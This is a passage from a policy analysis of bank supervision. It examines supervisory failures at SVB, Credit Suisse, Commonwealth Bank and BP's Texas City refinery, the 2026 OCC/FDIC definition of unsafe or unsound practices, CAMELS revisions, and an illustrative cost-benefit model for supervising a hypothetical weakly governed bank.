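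Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022 but did not act promptly. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* gives two of the reasons: staff were afraid to act unless they were certain of being right, and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. If this is correct, it weakens the argument that governance work had distracted them, because supervisors who know about a danger but wait for certainty would not necessarily act sooner if they had fewer subjects to examine.

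The two reviews partly disagree about why staff were so cautious. In 2023, staff repeatedly told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The reviewers found no formal policy requiring staff to hold back, but they described a change in what staff believed their superiors wanted. Starling concluded that neither the 2018 regulatory changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision, caused the delays. The change that Barr's reviewers described could have happened without a directive.

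The independence of both reviews is open to question. Barr was reviewing an institution he helped to lead, and American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported a complaint by Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution that the 2023 report left out facts that reflected badly on the Federal Reserve. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Quarles, whose policies it would have to judge. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, described Starling's first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they do not independently confirm those reviews' conclusion that supervisors were slow.

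### Credit Suisse

On 15 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, and the Swiss National Bank announced that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), the bank had received full marks months earlier for its resolution planning, the preparations for winding it up in an orderly way.

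Credit Suisse's other figures were poor. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability described years of scandals, flawed strategies and low profitability, and the bank lost 7.3 billion Swiss francs in 2022. It is therefore an example of a bank that satisfied the rules despite poor results. Even a supervisor who watched only profits would have been worried.

Even Credit Suisse's capital figures were less reassuring than they seemed, because FINMA had given the bank relief from part of its capital requirements in 2017. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) criticised this relief. Without it, the parent bank would have fallen short of its requirements before the rescue. When supervisors can adjust a requirement, a bank may meet it partly because they were lenient.

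FINMA knew the bank's governance in great detail. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points for the bank to correct, 113 of which it considered highly urgent or critical. Officials later said that serious deficiencies in risk management had contributed to practically all of the bank's problems, according to The Swiss Times' *FINMA wants new instruments after CS crisis*.

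FINMA also took enforcement action, completing eleven proceedings against the bank from 2012 onwards. After investigating funds that Credit Suisse had run with the finance company Greensill, it ordered the bank in February 2023 to document the responsibilities of about 600 senior employees. The order came two years after the funds had closed and less than three weeks before the bank lost its independence. According to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023), FINMA claimed to have intervened "early and resolutely" but said that managers had repeatedly resisted, sometimes by asking for relief from the rules. FINMA (2023) attributed the final loss of confidence to poor execution of the bank's strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. Customers withdrew their money much as they did at SVB, but over months.

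The parliamentary committee also blamed years of mismanagement and found no official misconduct that had caused the crisis, but it regretted that FINMA's supervision had not been more effective, as INSOL Europe reported. FINMA (2024) replied that it lacked powers its foreign counterparts have, including the power to impose fines, to hold named managers responsible and to intervene earlier. FINMA has an obvious interest in this explanation, and SVB gives reason to doubt that it is complete. American supervisors could have sought penalties or binding orders, but they were still drafting an informal agreement when the bank failed. FINMA's complaint is still plausible as a partial explanation, because a bank that faces few consequences for ignoring 382 requests may well ignore more.

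### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank was Australia's largest bank, had ample capital and made a profit of nearly A$10 billion in the year to June 2017. In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the agency responsible for preventing money laundering, sued it. AUSTRAC alleged, among other things, that the bank had failed to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time, most of them made through its deposit machines. The bank later agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty.

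The bank's prudential regulator, APRA, then appointed John Laker, Jillian Broadbent and Graeme Samuel to examine its governance. Their *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) concluded that continued financial success had made the bank less alert to risks, especially those that don't appear directly in the accounts, such as misconduct and failures to comply with the law. The board and its committees had not challenged managers enough, and it was unclear who was responsible for the most important of these risks. The bank's framework for managing operational risk worked better on paper than in practice. Senior managers' pay had hardly been cut when things went wrong.

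This bank resembled Bank A much more than Credit Suisse did, since its profits were high and nobody doubted its solvency. But APRA commissioned the inquiry after another agency had alleged thousands of breaches of the law, not because it had noticed a passive board during eight good years. An outcome therefore prompted the examination, even though the accounts still looked healthy.

In May 2018 APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. This was equivalent to adding A$12.5 billion to its risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to calculate a bank's capital ratio, and it lowered that ratio by just under 0.3 percentage points. A bank of this size could easily afford it. The bank also gave a legally binding undertaking to carry out the inquiry's recommendations, and APRA agreed to consider removing the extra requirement once the bank had made enough progress. A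 few months earlier, the Federal Reserve had taken a harsher measure against Wells Fargo by capping its growth.

APRA halved the extra requirement in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022, after the bank had completed its improvement programme. The programme probably made the bank better at dealing with the kind of problems AUSTRAC had found. Nobody has shown that a collapse was likely, so APRA cannot be credited with preventing one. The stronger justification for acting was that weak governance had already allowed repeated breaches of the law, although these did not endanger the bank's solvency.

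### BP's refinery at Texas City

Companies can make similar mistakes when the main figure is an injury rate. By 2004 BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had a low and improving rate of personal injuries, such as falls, cuts and burns. BP used this rate as an important measure of safety. On 23 March 2005, workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. Liquid escaped through a vent stack that was open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them contractors in or near temporary trailers, and injured about 180.

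A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined safety at BP's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. A refinery can reduce falls by making people hold handrails, but that doesn't stop a tower from overflowing. The injury rate was probably accurate for the injuries it covered, but it contained very little information about the risk of explosions.

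People at the refinery knew that it was more dangerous than its injury rate suggested. The plant's manager had commissioned a survey of workers, and in January 2005 the consultants reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe. Three workers had also died in accidents there during 2004. Deaths were the plant's most serious results, but they were too rare to have much effect on its injury rate.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had visited the refinery several times, mostly after someone had died. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), OSHA concentrated its planned inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and did not comprehensively inspect how the refinery controlled its major hazards. This was outcome-based supervision, which is a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors for most workplaces. But at Texas City, OSHA was relying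 on the same statistic that had misled BP. In 1992 it had cited the refinery's previous owner for a similar vent system, but withdrew the citation as part of a settlement.

After the explosion, OSHA fined BP more than $21 million, then a record. In 2007 the agency began a national programme to inspect how refineries control major hazards.

### What cases like these can establish

Investigators studied all four organisations because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often weak governance is harmless. Testing governance ratings requires comparing failure and false-alarm rates, which these cases do not allow.

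The Baker panel came closest to looking at organisations that had escaped disaster. It studied all five of BP's American refineries and found weaknesses of varying severity in how each one controlled major hazards. Only Texas City had suffered an explosion on this scale. Five refineries under one owner are far too few to estimate how often such weaknesses lead to disaster, but they illustrate that serious weaknesses can persist without one.

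A single case can still refute a general claim. SVB in 2021 shows that a bank with good earnings and satisfactory grades can have dangerously weak governance. Cases can also show whether warnings existed beforehand, if the evidence is dated. Examiners criticised SVB's risk management in March 2019, four years before the bank failed, and the Texas City survey came two months before the explosion. Hindsight may affect how much importance we give these documents, but it cannot have affected their contents.

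Dated records also show how supervisors used what they knew, which can't be seen in averages over thousands of banks. Because SVB's results were good, examiners kept a governance grade that their own criticisms did not support. Officials then treated that grade as a reason to delay the next one. A supervisor who suspects that Bank A's board is weak could keep the bank's profits from influencing the grade by grading the board before looking at them. The supervisor would also need the legal authority to act on the grade while profits were still good.

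## The legal grounds for acting before any loss

American bank regulators need a legal ground to order a bank to change how it runs itself. They usually rely on section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets them act against an "unsafe or unsound practice". A regulator can order the bank to stop the practice and, in worse cases, fine it. The FDIC can also end the bank's deposit insurance. The same section covers breaches of law and of directors' duties, but nobody has found either at Bank A. To act against Bank A, a regulator would therefore have to call its decisions unsafe or unsound, a phrase the Act does not define.

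Congress made clear that regulators need not wait for a loss. The Act allows a regulator to issue an order when it has reasonable cause to believe that a bank is about to engage in an unsafe practice. The argument is about how likely and how serious the future harm must be, and what kind of harm counts.

### The Horne definition and its limits

The power to issue these orders dates from 1966. John Horne chaired the agency that supervised savings associations, which took household deposits and made mortgages. While Congress was considering the power, he offered a definition that members read into the record of both chambers. It covered conduct that was "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that, if continued, could cause "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds.

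Read literally, this gives supervisors grounds to act against a great many poor decisions, because it covers consequences that are merely possible and counts abnormal risk, as well as loss, as a bad consequence. In the same debates, Representative Wright Patman described the new powers more narrowly, as tools that "relate strictly to the insurance risk".

Courts have both supported and limited regulators' discretion to decide which practices are unsafe. In *Groos National Bank* (1978), a federal appeals court found that Congress had meant to leave the "progressive definition" of unsafe practices to the regulators' expertise. Three years later, in *Gulf Federal*, the same court accepted Horne's wording as authoritative but refused to let his old agency extend it. The agency had argued that a savings association's conduct might make the public lose confidence in the association. The court replied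 that accepting this argument would lead to "open-ended supervision", because the agency could then step in whenever it thought customers might doubt the fairness of their contracts, even if nobody doubted the association's finances.

The court objected to the kind of harm, not its timing. An examiner can link almost any fault, even missing minutes, to a loss of confidence by speculating about a long enough chain of events. After *Gulf Federal*, an examiner who dislikes how Bank A's directors behave must connect that behaviour to the bank's financial soundness, but need not show that the damage has already happened.

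### The two tests in the 2026 rule

The OCC and the FDIC have now written their own definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Their rule took effect on 2 November 2026 and, according to the Federal Register (2026), applies to the 986 institutions the OCC supervises and about 2,700 supervised by the FDIC. The Federal Reserve did not join it. The rule also sets a looser test for a matter requiring attention (MRA).

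| | Unsafe or unsound practice | MRA |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same |
| Future harm | If continued, *likely* to harm the bank's financial condition materially, or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | If continued, *could reasonably be expected* to do either, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions |
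| Past harm | Enough if material, but not required | The same |
| Other route | None | An actual violation of a banking law |

Neither test requires a past loss. The rule also defines harm to include both losses and other negative effects on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are five of the six CAMELS headings. A bank that has made itself much more vulnerable to a rise in interest rates has arguably suffered harm before losing any money. The definition omits the sixth heading, management, so a board's failure to ask questions does not count as harm until an examiner can trace its effect to one of the other five.

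The requirement of imprudence protects banks that take sensible risks. Without it, the agencies point out, a bank could be liable simply for taking a risk of serious harm, even though banking involves taking risks. The agencies declined to publish a list of prudent standards and left examiners to judge what is prudent. They agreed that a bank need not adopt the best practices examiners have seen at its competitors, but they kept the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, which matters if all the banks in a region are lending too much on commercial property.

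### What "likely" excludes

The agencies had asked whether to set a numerical threshold for "likely", such as 10% or 51%. Some commenters wanted it to mean more likely than not, and one thought it could mean "very probable". Another wanted to require that the harm be imminent or nearly so. Critics of the rule preferred to cover harm that was "reasonably foreseeable" or that would follow under plausible stress, and several pointed out that Horne had spoken only of *possible* consequences.

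The agencies kept "likely" without setting a numerical probability or a time limit. The harm must be more than speculative or possible. An examiner cannot rely on the chance that a fault might combine with other faults or events to cause serious harm, unless that result is itself likely. This definition is narrower than Horne's. The agencies say it reflects their experience and policy and fits within the authority Congress gave them. They do not claim that the Act requires it, so their successors could presumably adopt a wider definition through another rule.

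The lack of a deadline matters because the test concerns what happens if the practice continues. Suppose a lending practice will do serious harm in the next severe slump, and such a slump has a one in ten chance of starting in any year. The chance of at least one within *n* years is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

| Years the practice continues | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 7 | 52% |
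| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Two examiners could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether harm is likely if one is considering the next year and the other the next decade. The agencies say that the right period depends on the facts, including how certain the projected conditions are and how large the harm could be. They also say that "if continued" does not let examiners rely on a mere possibility. Examiners therefore can't keep lengthening the period until harm becomes certain, but they could still choose three years or ten.

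The second kind of harm, a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, may give supervisors more room to act. The practice must be likely to create a *risk* of loss, which is easier to show than a likely loss. The agencies say this covers practices that materially increase a bank's probability of failing at the fund's expense. Their example is a bank that has not arranged emergency funding. It may be in no danger today, but it could run out of cash under stress. A small bank can meet this test too, because the risk has to be material, but the dollar amount does not.

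In the invented figures used earlier for Bank A, weak governance raises the bank's yearly chance of failure tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. A regulator could argue that this increase is material even though the bank would probably survive for years. The increase would be hard to prove for a single bank, however, because the evidence on management grades concerns groups of banks.

### Foreseeable conditions, and the claim about Silicon Valley Bank

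The MRA test sets a lower bar. "Reasonably foreseeable" conditions need not be the most probable ones and can include a range of outcomes. An examiner can therefore ask what a recession or a jump in interest rates would do to a bank without predicting either. The agencies exclude speculative concerns and require "objective facts and sound reasoning" for both tests. They sensibly refused to make examiners calculate the probability of harm, because the figure would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision.

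The agencies say this test could have dealt with the risks that brought down SVB, because throughout 2022 an examiner could have foreseen a considerable rise in interest rates and issued an MRA about the bank's vulnerability to it. That seems to be a correct reading of the rule. But the Federal Reserve's examiners were already free to issue such a finding and did not do so until November 2022, so a lack of permission had not held them back. A more useful question is whether the rule would have let an examiner issue the MRA in 2021, when SVB could still have complied cheaply. The agencies' wording probably allows it, though SVB's managers would have called the concern speculative.

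The rule might also have improved SVB's supervision by requiring the examiners who criticised the bank's governance in May 2022 to name the financial harm that could follow. That might have led them to examine the bonds sooner, but they might instead have dropped the findings because they could not yet prove the connection.

An MRA requires a bank to take corrective action, but failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. If the bank refuses, the regulator must still meet the stricter test for such a practice before it can issue an order on that ground.

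### Violations and observations

The agencies can issue an MRA for a violation of banking law even if it doesn't threaten the bank's finances. They intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as those that are systemic, have a more than minimal effect on customers or involve insiders dealing for their own benefit. Banking law here includes the rules against money laundering but not, for example, zoning law. A case like Commonwealth Bank of Australia's, which involved thousands of late reports but no danger to solvency, would easily qualify.

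The FDIC has since applied similar thinking to consumer protection. National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026) describes guidance of 2 December under which a violation will count as highly severe only if it requires more than $50,000 in repayments to customers, up from $10,000. Examiners will base a bank's consumer compliance rating mainly on its violations and how effectively it deals with them. This is mostly outcome-based supervision. It suits consumer law quite well, because overcharges tend to appear in the records long before anything catastrophic happens.

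Weak governance usually does not break a law of this kind. American regulators publish guidelines on safety and soundness, but under the rule a bank does not commit a violation by departing from them. An examiner who finds a weakness that meets neither part of the MRA test can only make a supervisory observation.

A bank that receives an observation does not have to correct the weakness, write a plan or show the observation to its board, although an examiner may mention it to the directors informally. Examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank has acted on it, or to turn it into an MRA only because the bank has ignored it year after year. They can do so only if something changes at the bank or in its surroundings so that the weakness now meets the MRA test. One commenter asked that examiners be able to escalate after repeated refusals, and the agencies replied that banks must exercise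 their own judgement unless an MRA or an order requires otherwise.

This is a defensible way to stop suggestions from turning into unofficial rules, but it is a serious limitation when the weakness is the board's habit of ignoring warnings. If the directors dismiss five reasonable observations in a row, an examiner learns something about their judgement, yet the dismissals do not strengthen the legal case. However, the agencies do allow the facts behind an observation to count towards a bank's rating.

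The rule does not cover individual directors and managers. The agencies had planned to include them, then realised that even serious misconduct by a loan officer at a very large bank could rarely do material harm to the whole institution. If the rule applied, the officer might escape any penalty and repeat the conduct at a smaller bank. For individuals, the agencies will keep using their earlier standards and the appeal courts' decisions.

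### Objections about rare disasters and weak controls

The agencies received 36 comments on their draft. Some critics said that supervisors who step in only once material harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Others said that the test would stop supervisors from dealing with severe but improbable events. For example, few people would call harm likely if a practice had a 2% chance each year of destroying a bank, but most would not want their savings there. The chance of destruction would be 18% over ten years and would take 35 years to exceed 50%.

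The agencies answered that "likely" strikes the right balance between probability, clarity and simplicity. This barely addresses the example of the 2% risk. Other parts of the rule address it better. A larger potential harm can justify a longer period, the deposit insurance test covers an increased risk of failure, and an MRA requires a lower probability. So examiners have some ways to deal with rare disasters, but each depends on a generous reading of the rule, and banks will argue for a strict one.

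Critics also predicted that the emphasis on financial risk would encourage banks to improve their results by cutting back on controls. A bank that cuts its audit staff saves money immediately, and the cost may not appear until the next recession. The agencies said they expect banks to operate prudently and that regulators would deal with any material risks that arose. Expecting banks to be prudent does not address the incentive the critics described.

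The OCC concedes part of the critics' case in its estimate of the rule's effects. It accepts that the narrower test for MRAs could delay the discovery of risks and so lead to higher costs, losses and, in extreme cases, a bank's failure. It thinks this is unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most important risks. It also expects fewer MRAs to save banks more than $100 million a year on consultants, staff time and new systems. Both effects are plausible, but the savings will begin at once and the OCC can estimate them, while any failure that an earlier MRA would have prevented might be years away and hard to trace to the rule.

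Some commenters also objected that a large bank can create or spread a problem without suffering much itself. The agencies treat danger to the wider financial system separately from the safety of each bank, though they lower the threshold for material harm for banks whose size and activities carry more risk. They will look at individual business lines in a very large bank, but in a small one they more often look at the whole loan book.

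### When one bad grade is enough

A regulator can also put pressure on a bank through supervisory ratings, which do not require a finding of an unsafe practice. The Federal Reserve changed its ratings for the largest groups in November 2025. Under the old rules, a group with a single deficient grade lost its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to buy other firms and enter new businesses. Since January 2026, a group can have one Deficient-1 grade and still count as well managed. A group with a Deficient-2, the lowest grade, still loses that status. A Deficient-2 also still creates a presumption that the Federal Reserve will take formal action (PolicyRisk, *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers*, 2025).

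Bowman justified the change by citing the mismatch she had complained of between large banks' finances and their ratings. Barr dissented. The change is hardest to defend when a group's only deficient grade is for governance, because a group whose board cannot control its risks is not well managed in any ordinary sense, however much capital it holds today.

Australian and Canadian supervisors, by contrast, use a "weakest-link" approach, in which the worst area largely determines the overall rating, even if other areas are strong. The reasoning is that one serious weakness can cause a bank to fail.

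A simple calculation can show the trade-off in this choice. Suppose examiners grade a sound area as deficient 10% of the time and a weak area as deficient 80% of the time. Suppose also that errors in different areas are unrelated and that every deficient grade is Deficient-1.

| Grades needed to lose "well managed" status | Sound bank loses it | Bank weak only in governance loses it |
|---|---|---|
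| One deficient grade | 27% | 84% |
| Two deficient grades | 3% | 15% |

Requiring two grades removes nearly all the false alarms, which helps well-run banks, but it also misses about 85% of the banks whose only weakness is governance. The other 15% lose their status only because an examiner has misjudged their capital or liquidity. For a bank like Bank A, with good figures and a weak board, the requirement is close to no test at all unless the governance grade falls to Deficient-2.

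Under the old weakest-link approach, a sound bank could be wrongly graded deficient in any of three areas, so more than a quarter of sound banks would have lost their status in this example. A supervisor could keep that approach and reduce these errors by having a second team check each deficient grade before it takes effect.

### The new CAMELS

The May 2026 proposal would make a similar change for ordinary banks. It is the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996 and would affect more than 8,500 institutions, according to Jauquet and colleagues. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) describes the narrower management rating as central to the proposal.

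The proposal in the Federal Register would generally allow a management rating of 3 or worse only when weak risk management results in material financial risk. The exceptions are unreliable financial reports, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of law. For the composite rating, the agencies proposed that weak risk management alone should justify a 4 or 5 only if it has visibly worsened the bank's finances or created material financial risk. This test can also be met before a loss, because material financial risk is sufficient.

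The agencies also proposed to remove several factors from the management rating, including the bank's plans for replacing its senior managers and its response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Removing the second is surprising, since examiners can easily check how a bank has responded. Together with the rule on observations, the proposal would let a bank disregard an examiner's advice without risking an MRA for doing so, and its disregard would not normally count in its management rating either.

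Other parts of the proposal are easier to support. Examiners could consider factors outside the published list only in exceptional circumstances or when business practices had changed, and they would have to explain why. The market risk rating would explicitly include how a bank's interest income had recently responded to rate changes, one of the warning signs at SVB.

Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that "material financial risk", the proposal's central term, had no clear legal meaning. Supervisors worry that banks will contest every poor grade, while banks worry that a future examiner will read the term broadly.

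The final revisions, which the FFIEC announced on 4 December, keep the basic structure of CAMELS and tie ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. The announcement gives no further detail, so the specific wording proposed in May may have changed. The revisions are only recommendations that each agency must adopt for itself. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the OCC expects to publish its own proposal shortly and that its examiners will use the old ratings until it adopts one. National banks are therefore still rated under the old definitions, which give management "special consideration".

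### Bank A under the American tests

Most of an examiner's concerns about Bank A would support only an observation, because neither the directors' passivity nor their habit of raising limits is tied to a particular financial harm. The decision about commercial property loans could support more than that, because it involves specific dates and figures.

Bank A's commercial property loans equal 240% of its capital. The risk department first estimated that a severe slump would destroy 12% of those loans. The bank would then lose 0.12 × 240% = 28.8% of its capital, which is more than the 25% maximum set by the board's own rule. Under the later estimate of 9%, the bank would lose 21.6%, which the rule allows.

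| What the examiner can show | Strongest likely response under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| An expired validation certificate | Observation |
| Directors who seldom challenge managers | Observation |
| A limit that rises whenever lending approaches it | Observation |
| Directors raised the property limit without seeing the first estimate, but the 9% estimate holds up | Observation |
| The same decision, and the 12% estimate proves right | MRA |
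| The 12% estimate proves right, and property prices are already falling sharply | Perhaps an unsafe or unsound practice |

The fifth row satisfies the MRA test fairly well. Changing a model without good reason after an unwelcome result, and withholding the first estimate from the board, is hard to defend as prudent. Bank A could hardly call a severe slump unforeseeable, because its board wrote a rule about one. A loss of more than a quarter of its capital would surely be material at a large bank, and probably at a small one, although the agencies set a higher threshold for small banks that carry less risk. The bank's best defence would be to show that the later estimate was right.

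The same facts would not clearly amount to an unsafe or unsound practice while property prices were steady. On the figures used earlier, the chance of a slump within three years is 27%, so an examiner would have to argue for considering a longer period. Once prices were falling, the argument would be much easier, but Bank A would find it harder to sell or refinance the loans, so an order would be least useful at about the time it was legally safest. This is why the MRA matters so much to early supervision.

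The management rating depends on the same evidence. Under the definitions proposed in May, an examiner who could prove only the passive habits would generally have to give Bank A a 2. If the 12% estimate were confirmed, the examiner could argue that weak risk management had resulted in material financial risk, and give the bank a 3.

### Powers in other countries

Supervisors elsewhere can often act on the weakness itself. In the United Kingdom, conducting business prudently is a condition of being allowed to operate as a bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, can impose requirements on a bank that is failing to meet such a condition or is likely to fail. It can also impose them when it considers this desirable to advance its objectives, which include the safety and soundness of firms. Bank A could challenge the decision before a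 tribunal, but the regulator would not have to show that serious financial harm was likely.

The ECB's powers come from the 2013 regulation that made it the euro area's bank supervisor. It can require changes when a bank has breached its requirements or will probably do so within twelve months. It can also act when its review finds that the bank's arrangements and processes, together with its capital and liquidity, do not ensure that its risks are soundly managed and covered. The last ground suits Bank A best. The ECB would still have to explain why the board's habits left the bank's risks badly managed, and a bank can challenge the decision in court if the explanation is poor.

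Much of Australia's guidance on governance is legally binding. APRA's prudential standards require a bank to have an effective board and a sound system for managing risk, so a profitable bank can be in breach if its board is weak enough. APRA can also direct a bank to act when it has reason to believe the bank is likely to breach a standard, and it can raise the bank's capital requirement, as it did with Commonwealth Bank.

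Swiss law also requires banks to be properly organised and run by people fit for the job, and FINMA can order a bank to correct a breach or other irregularity. After the Credit Suisse crisis, FINMA said it lacked certain powers, such as the power to impose fines. These powers would mainly help it make a bank correct its faults, rather than establish that the faults exist.

The British and euro-area laws would let a supervisor require action from Bank A's board much earlier than the OCC and FDIC rule does. They also make it easier for a supervisor to impose a personal preference about how boards should behave, which is what the court in *Gulf Federal* feared. The American test requires an examiner to explain the harm more clearly. In the property case an examiner could probably do so, but only after obtaining the first estimate, which the bank's directors had never seen.

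## How closely to supervise, and when to stop

A supervisor with legal grounds to act still has to decide how much to ask of the bank. Many measures impose little burden and are easy to reverse. A supervisor who is unsure about Bank A's board can start with those and leave the drastic ones until the evidence is stronger.

### From extra reports to removing managers

The Basel Committee's 2018 survey of early intervention sorts supervisors' usual actions into stages, from routine reviews of a healthy bank to winding up a failed one. In the earlier stages, supervisors ask for more reports, send in specialists and meet the board. Later they demand changes to the business plan, require extra capital or limit growth. Balan and colleagues also suggest making a senior person or a board subcommittee responsible for fixing problems, and replacing senior officials when a bank needs a change of culture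 or strategy. At Bank A, the main choices might be as follows.

| Measure | What it would mean at Bank A | Main cost to the bank | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reporting | A monthly list of requests for higher limits, with reasons | Staff time | The reports are incomplete, or the old pattern continues |
| Targeted examination | A review of six decisions about limits | Weeks of managers' time, perhaps an outside expert's fee | Managers cannot explain serious faults |
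| Named director responsible for repairs | One director answers for getting every loss estimate to the board | That director's time and reputation | The bank misses a deadline or repeats a fault |
| Extra capital | 10% more capital | More expensive funding, or less lending | Risks grow faster than capital |
| Limit on growth | No increase in commercial property loans | Lost customers and profits | Managers cannot control the business they already have |
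| Removal of managers | A new chief executive or new directors | Lost experience, disruption, perhaps alarmed depositors | The bank is no longer viable |

The order is not strict. The Basel Committee places extra capital requirements and growth limits in the same stage, and a limit on one kind of lending can cost a bank less than a large capital requirement.

Extra capital protects other people from a board's mistakes but doesn't make the mistakes less likely. Balan and colleagues argue that no amount of extra capital can compensate for weak governance. Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness*, a literature review for the Basel Committee, that extra capital requirements reduce banks' risk, but not always as effectively as other measures. At Bank A the requirement could even backfire, because the bank's property limit is 260% of its capital.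 If its capital rose by 10%, the limit would allow 10% more property lending, so the supervisor would also have to fix the limit in dollars.

Naming a responsible director takes little effort, and it makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is doing the work. Badev and colleagues found that rules holding individual managers accountable can improve governance, especially when they affect managers' pay and the supervisor can enforce them. The choice of person matters. For example, Bank A's chief risk officer, whose letter about the property limit never reached the directors, would be a poor choice.

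A supervisor should move to a harsher measure when the bank misses a deadline or repeats a fault, or when new evidence suggests greater danger. Balan and colleagues recommend written procedures for this. The supervisor needs deadlines too, as the Federal Reserve's unfinished agreement with SVB showed. Some American measures take effect automatically when a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds, but Bank A's capital will look adequate until the losses arrive.

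The supervisor also doesn't have to try every step in order. If property prices began to fall, it would be foolish to spend six months reading extra reports before stopping new property loans. American examiners would still have to meet the legal tests for an MRA or an order.

### When close supervision of Bank A is worth its cost

A rough calculation using only assumed numbers can show how sure a supervisor needs to be that Bank A is weakly governed before supervising it closely.

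- If Bank A fails, people other than its owners lose $10 billion.
- Close supervision costs $50 million a year, including examiners' pay, managers' time and sound loans that the bank turns down.
- If Bank A is weakly governed, close supervision cuts its yearly chance of failure by 30%, from 5% to 3.5%.
- If Bank A is strongly governed, close supervision has no benefit.

At a weakly governed bank, close supervision therefore prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.30 × $10 billion = $150 million a year. The supervisor does not know whether Bank A is weak, so the expected benefit is $150 million multiplied by *P*, the probability that it is. Supervision pays if

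*P* × $150 million > $50 million,

which is true when *P* is greater than one third. In a year that turned out to be benign, the money would have bought nothing, but nobody knows in advance which years will be benign.

Given its eight-year record, Bank A has a 41% probability of being weak. That is just enough to justify close supervision, with an expected gain of about $11 million a year after costs. The supervisor could first examine some of the board's decisions, using a method that gives an adverse result at 70% of weak banks and 30% of strong ones. An adverse result would multiply the odds of weakness by 70/30, raising the probability to about 62%, while a clean result would multiply them by 30/70, lowering it to about 23%. At 23%, close supervision would no longer be justified.

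The examination is useful because it can change the decision. Supervising closely only after an adverse result raises the expected gain from about $11 million to about $20 million a year. An examination that costs less than the difference, about $8 million, pays for itself within a year.

One examination would be less useful to a supervisor who began with a firmer opinion. Someone who initially put the probability of weakness at 20% would reach only 29% after the eight-year record and an adverse result, still below one third. Someone who began at 80% would still be at 54% after a clean result. Neither would act differently after one examination, though two or three might persuade them.

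The answer also changes with the other assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Probability of weakness needed | After the record alone (41%) | After an adverse result (62%) | After a clean result (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Supervise closely | Supervise closely | Do not |
| Failure costs outsiders $6 billion | 56% | Do not | Supervise closely | Do not |
| Failure costs outsiders $30 billion | 11% | Supervise closely | Supervise closely | Supervise closely |
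| Supervision costs $20 million a year | 13% | Supervise closely | Supervise closely | Supervise closely |
| A strong bank also loses $50 million a year of good business | 50% | Do not | Supervise closely | Do not |
| Supervision cuts a weak bank's risk by only 10% | 100% | Do not | Do not | Do not |

The second row could describe the same $10 billion failure if $4 billion of the loss fell on the bank's own shareholders, who chose to take the risk. Whether their losses should count is partly a question of values, and here the answer determines whether the record alone is enough. The last row shows that even if supervisors are right about the board, close supervision wastes money if it hardly changes what the bank does.

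A supervisor can also compare measures with one another. Suppose that extra reports and a named director together cost $5 million a year and reduce a weak bank's risk by 10%. A general limit on growth costs $200 million, including the supervision needed to enforce it, and halves the risk. The expected net gains, in millions of dollars a year, would be:

| Probability that Bank A is weak | Reports and a named director | Close supervision | Limit on growth |
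|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 6 | −16 | −143 |
| 41% | 15 | 11 | −98 |
| 62% | 26 | 43 | −46 |
| 100% | 45 | 100 | 50 |

When the probability of weakness is 41%, close supervision is better than doing nothing but worse than the light measures. It becomes better than the light measures only above 45%, so the one-third threshold is too low when a cheaper option is available. On these figures, the supervisor should start with the reports and the named director, examine the board's decisions, and move to close supervision if the result is adverse. The limit on growth is never the best choice on these figures, but if Bank A's failure would cost $30 billion and the measures cost the same as before, it would be the best of the three once the probability of weakness passed 50%.

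Dismissing managers is harder to justify because the supervisor cannot easily undo it. After one adverse examination, there is still a 38% chance that Bank A is well governed, in which case the supervisor would be removing good managers from a successful bank.

### How much supervision reduces risk

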